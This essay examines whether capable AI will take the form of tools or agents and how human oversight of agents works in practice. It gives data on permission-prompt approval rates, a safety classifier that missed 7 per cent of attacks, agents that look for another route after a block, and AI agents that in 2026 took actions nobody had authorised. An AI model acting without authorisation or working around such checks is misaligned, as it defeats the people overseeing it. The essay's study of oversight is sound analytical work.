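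The person may also stop contributing anything useful. In advanced chess, where people and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, human players left most of the play to the programs and picked among their suggestions. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 teams increasingly won because the opposing team's humans made mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly found that people tend to lower the performance of an AI that is better than they are. But everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, so the human players never had to watch for a program pursuing the wrong goal.

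Commercial pressure can also turn a tool into something like an agent, even when a person still makes the decisions. Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a tool, but Gwern points out that its owner wants traffic and advertising revenue, and doubtless tests different versions to see which one people use most. YouTube once recommended videos by predicting what a user would watch next. It then adopted reinforcement learning, which took account of the later effects of each recommendation. A developer of the new system called it YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said that it could "lead the users toward a different state". Viewers still choose every video, so there is a human in the loop, but the system's reward now depends on influencing those choices.

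Gwern accepts that laws, the fear of rare disasters and the risk of many machines failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. The pressure to adopt them varies with the work. Suppose a review costs £50 and catches half of the plans that would do £1 million of damage. It pays for itself if more than one plan in 10,000 is that harmful. A hospital might well meet this condition, whereas a trading firm could lose far more than £50 by waiting. But an organisation will usually count only the damage it has to pay for. If patients or neighbours bear the loss, the review may look like a waste of money even when it is worth having.

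### Choosing what to learn from

A simple search illustrates Gwern's second argument. Suppose researchers want to find the lowest effective dose of a drug among 1,000 possible doses, and every higher dose also works. If they test doses at random, they will need hundreds of tests to find it. If they start in the middle and use each result to choose the next dose, they can halve the remaining range each time and finish in ten tests. In the theoretical results Gwern cites, choosing examples this way reduces the number needed for an error of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

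He finds the same advantage at every level of a modern AI system. A neural network can choose which parts of an image to examine closely and how long to work on a hard question. During training, a program can pick the most informative examples or adjust the network's design. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself.

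A tool that learns only from experts' records also lacks examples of what happens after the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them. Go programs trained only on human games could respond badly to strategies so poor that no human would have tried them. A medical tool trained on the notes of competent doctors might have similar gaps, so its advice could be dangerous in an unusual case even though the tool itself never acts.

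Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose only to report, as a tool does. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

The main weakness of this argument is that "action" covers very different things. Choosing which part of an X-ray to examine changes nothing outside the computer, and a planner can make millions of such choices and still hand its plan to a person. AlphaGo's games against itself also took place inside computers. In its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, a person placed its stones on the board, though his job didn't include judging the moves. Much of Gwern's evidence therefore shows that a capable tool needs a powerful search inside it, which was Bostrom's worry, but not that the machine must carry out the result.

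Some learning requires experiments in the world. People can run the experiments that a machine proposes, but this takes longer. An hour spent approving the next test adds less than 1 per cent if each test is a week-long trial of a dose, but makes the work about 3,600 times slower if each test is a computer program that runs for a second. Where experiments matter, then, the argument about intelligence is also an argument about waiting. Drexler still expected narrow services to win economically.

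### The forecasts of 2012

Karnofsky predicted that very capable AI would take the form of tools by default, and Yudkowsky doubted it, but neither gave a date or a test. When *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* raised the question in April 2023, Karnofsky's forecast looked fairly good. Chatbots could write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, but did little unless somebody asked. People who had thought such general ability required an agent had reason to be surprised.

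The forecast has since held up poorly in software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used the AI company's models between late 2025 and early 2026. It defines an agent as a system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the longest one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. The typical stretch stayed at around 45 seconds.

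Nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public programming interface were in software, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic concluded that people let its models do less on their own than the models could handle. So the pressure Gwern described has not yet removed people from most work. In 2026, AI agents from more than one company took actions that nobody had authorised, which is closer to what Yudkowsky feared than to Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software.

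Karnofsky was right that people could use a broadly capable AI as a tool. He was also partly right that programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, since Claude Code can either show a plan for approval or go ahead with the work. He was wrong to expect that developers would usually build systems that only report their results. Gwern's economic prediction has held up well, at least in programming. His claim that tools will be less intelligent than agents is harder to test, because people now use the same models as both, and much of the models' skill comes from reinforcement learning in either case.

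### From approving to monitoring

Claude Code originally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default, but says it kept users from starting a large task and walking away.

In the company's February study, new users let the program run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had switched from approving each step to watching the work.

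That seems partly right, but people's reasons for interrupting have little to do with safety. The most common, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17 per cent interrupted because the program was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching also protects people only from harm they can undo, because a command may finish before anyone reacts. Most actions can probably be undone, but in a sample of nearly a million taken through the public interface, about 0.8 per cent, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible.

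About 73 per cent of the sampled actions appeared to involve a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people were less involved in the work that was hardest to check. One of Anthropic's own models classified the actions, and it had no information about whether anyone reviewed the results later.

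The program also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. Stopping to ask gives the person a chance to correct a misunderstanding, but a program that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

By the summer, Anthropic had decided that having users approve individual actions was not working. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped the prompts, and 62 per cent of users had at some point used that mode or turned off prompts for a whole type of command.

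A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. Anthropic therefore had a research firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was. The same commands went to an automatic classifier, which allows or blocks each action without asking the user.

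| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers blocked 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 89 per cent. If each command had needed approval from both, they would have blocked 89.6 per cent, so the testers would have added less than one percentage point. The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

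Real users might do better than the testers, who were working on someone else's code and had nothing of their own to lose. The company also had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts, and its classifier may be especially good at recognising the kinds of danger its staff thought to put in the test. But users' catch rate would have to be far higher than 13.6 per cent for them to count as a safeguard.

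Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion, though more weakly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those using the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

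On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making the classifier the default for individual subscribers and small teams. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. The program now prompts the user to take over approvals if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session. This limit matters because the program looks for another way to proceed after each block. In tests, the classifier missed 7 per cent of artificial attacks. If an agent kept attempting the same harmful action and each attempt had an independent 7 per cent chance of passing, it would succeed within three attempts about 20 per cent of the time, and with no limit it would eventually succeed. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

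Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work, compared with 3 per cent of single commands. Reviewing a plan is much closer to what Karnofsky had in mind. The user does it once, at a natural pause, and can judge the plan by what she wants done. A permission prompt interrupts the work with a technical question, and users nearly always answer yes. This suggests that overseers use their attention better when they review a few plans. However, the 39 per cent figure doesn't show that users recognised dangerous plans, since they may have rejected most of those plans because the program had misunderstood the job or chosen a method they disliked.

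### When the work outgrows the reviewers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, examined the same pressure among 802 developers at one software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. Output was counted in merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before adding them. The firm reached the target after ten months. By then, total pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

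During the study, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share that a human reviewer commented on fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a human with comments | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a human without comment | 50 | 146 |
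| Not reviewed by a human | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. According to He and colleagues, the company kept up by routing work around human review rather than by reviewing faster. We would expect this from Amdahl's law once AI had sped up writing code.

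The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same or fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automatic reviewers worked well, or perhaps the human reviewers had never caught much. But these measures miss faults that take a long time to appear, and they give almost no information about rare disasters, which are the main reason the designs discussed here include an overseer.

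The evidence also comes from a single company where conditions for AI were unusually favourable, with no limits on spending and many new projects. An older firm might see a smaller rise in output and less strain on its reviewers. In a hospital, where a bad decision is harder to reverse, managers might protect the time for review. They would have to do so deliberately, because a target like the company's, which counted merged pull requests, does not show what is happening to review.

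### The danger from the person

The person in the loop can also be the source of the danger. An oracle that answers every question truthfully and never tries to influence anyone will help a tyrant as readily as a doctor. Better boxing doesn't change this, because it limits what the oracle can do but not who can ask it questions.

In a passage that Gwern quotes, Bostrom writes that much would depend on who decides which questions to ask and in what order, and on who hears the answers. He also considers an oracle that refuses to answer when it predicts that answering would have consequences that are catastrophic by some rough standard. That standard would be shorter than a full account of human values, but somebody would have to write it, and the oracle would then be judging its users. An owner who controls the oracle might also be able to remove the refusal.

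Proposals from 2012 aimed to restrain the operators instead, for example by publishing the list of questions in advance or by requiring a nine-tenths vote. A published list lets outsiders object before the oracle answers. But a useful second question often depends on the first answer, so the operators would have to publish a new list and wait again. Outsiders may also fail to see what an innocent-looking question is for.

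The vote gives a small minority the power to stop an abuse. On a board of 20, nine-tenths means 18 votes, so three members can block a question. If each member independently has a 30 per cent chance of opposing an abusive question, at least three will oppose it about 96 per cent of the time. Under a simple majority, ten would have to oppose it, which would happen only about 5 per cent of the time. But the members won't be independent if the owner appoints them, and three members could also block a useful question, such as one about a vaccine. Neither rule binds another organisation with its own oracle, so the rules have to hold in every organisation that has one.

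Experiments can partly measure how much an obedient system adds to a malicious user's abilities. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted a series of biology tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI models and the internet, while the other could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core series, compared with about five in the internet-only group (6.6 per cent).

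The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was clearly more than chance. Across all the tasks combined, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI being anything from a small hindrance to a large benefit. It tested models from mid-2025, and current systems are much more capable, so it is weak evidence about what a novice could do today. It also did not cover people with training, who may gain more from an expert answer because they can carry it out.

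Keeping people involved helps guard against misuse, which conflicts with the economic case for replacing them. If a harmful project needs 50 people, any of them may refuse or warn somebody. An agent that does their work removes those chances, even if it does exactly what its owner asks. This benefit of human involvement doesn't depend on people being good at checking plans.

### Human oversight as a legal duty

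If competition leads companies to reduce the human role, a law could require them to keep it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing, and in regulated products such as medical devices. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

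These duties do not apply yet, so there is no record of how well Article 14 works. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A developer can easily meet its demands for a stop button and a list of the system's known faults. Making people notice errors is much harder, and being aware of automation bias doesn't cure it. Requiring two people will also help less than it seems to if both are poor at the task. If each independently caught 13.6 per cent of the errors, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, together they would catch about 25 per cent. They would catch fewer if each assumed that the other was being careful.

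In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies may make matters worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt faulty algorithms. An agency can tell the public that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, it can blame that person instead of the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

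Green argues that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review and reject the proposal. The experiment with dangerous commands is the kind of evidence he wants. Under the same rule, a company that relied on permission prompts as its safeguard would have had to test them, and on the figures above they would have failed.

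Green's proposal has limits too. An agency can test oversight of a benefits system by planting errors and counting how many the staff catch, but it can't plant a superhuman plan whose harm none of them would recognise. Testing could also show that no available form of oversight works, and the agency would then have to give up the system or use it without a safeguard. Green would give it up, but a government that fears falling behind may not.

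### Permitting tools and forbidding agents

A stricter approach is to prohibit the most dangerous combination of abilities. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, proposes this in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He argues that the danger comes from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He would let companies build systems with one or two of these properties, such as a superhuman program for designing proteins or a broad assistant that depends on its user. He calls the permitted systems tools, using the word more broadly than Karnofsky does, since some of them could act for themselves within a narrow task.

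Aguirre mainly proposes limiting computing power, with caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations per second for running one. He would also make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, and impose lighter duties on weaker or narrower systems. The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which his institute organised, also welcomes AI tools. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, but does not set out how to enforce the ban.

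Inspectors can check limits on computing, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. But a cap on computing doesn't distinguish tools from agents. It would stop a very large system that only predicts, such as a big enough Scientist AI, and allow a small one that acts. A cap also weakens as training methods improve. If training became three times as efficient every year, after three years 10²⁷ operations would achieve what would have taken 27 times as many at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and each reduction would make it apply to more companies.

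Competition is the other common objection. If agents are as useful as Gwern says, a country that forbids them gives an advantage to one that doesn't, and each government has a reason to cheat on an agreement. Aguirre answers that the winner of such a race would not control these systems, because nobody knows how to. If governments believed this, they would have much less reason to race. But a government that thinks it can control its own agents, or that expects only moderately dangerous ones, would still have reason to race. The argument for the ban therefore depends on persuading rival governments of the same risk, even though they will have different information and interests.

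Even with an agreement, regulators would need a definition of autonomy that works for real products. Tallinn's "master" program, a few lines of code, could turn a predictor into an agent, and a user could add it after the developer has passed inspection. Claude Code needs no extra code, since a user can switch between approving every action and approving none by changing a setting. A law that classed Claude Code as a tool because it asked for permission would also have covered the quarter of sessions in which users had turned off the permission requests.
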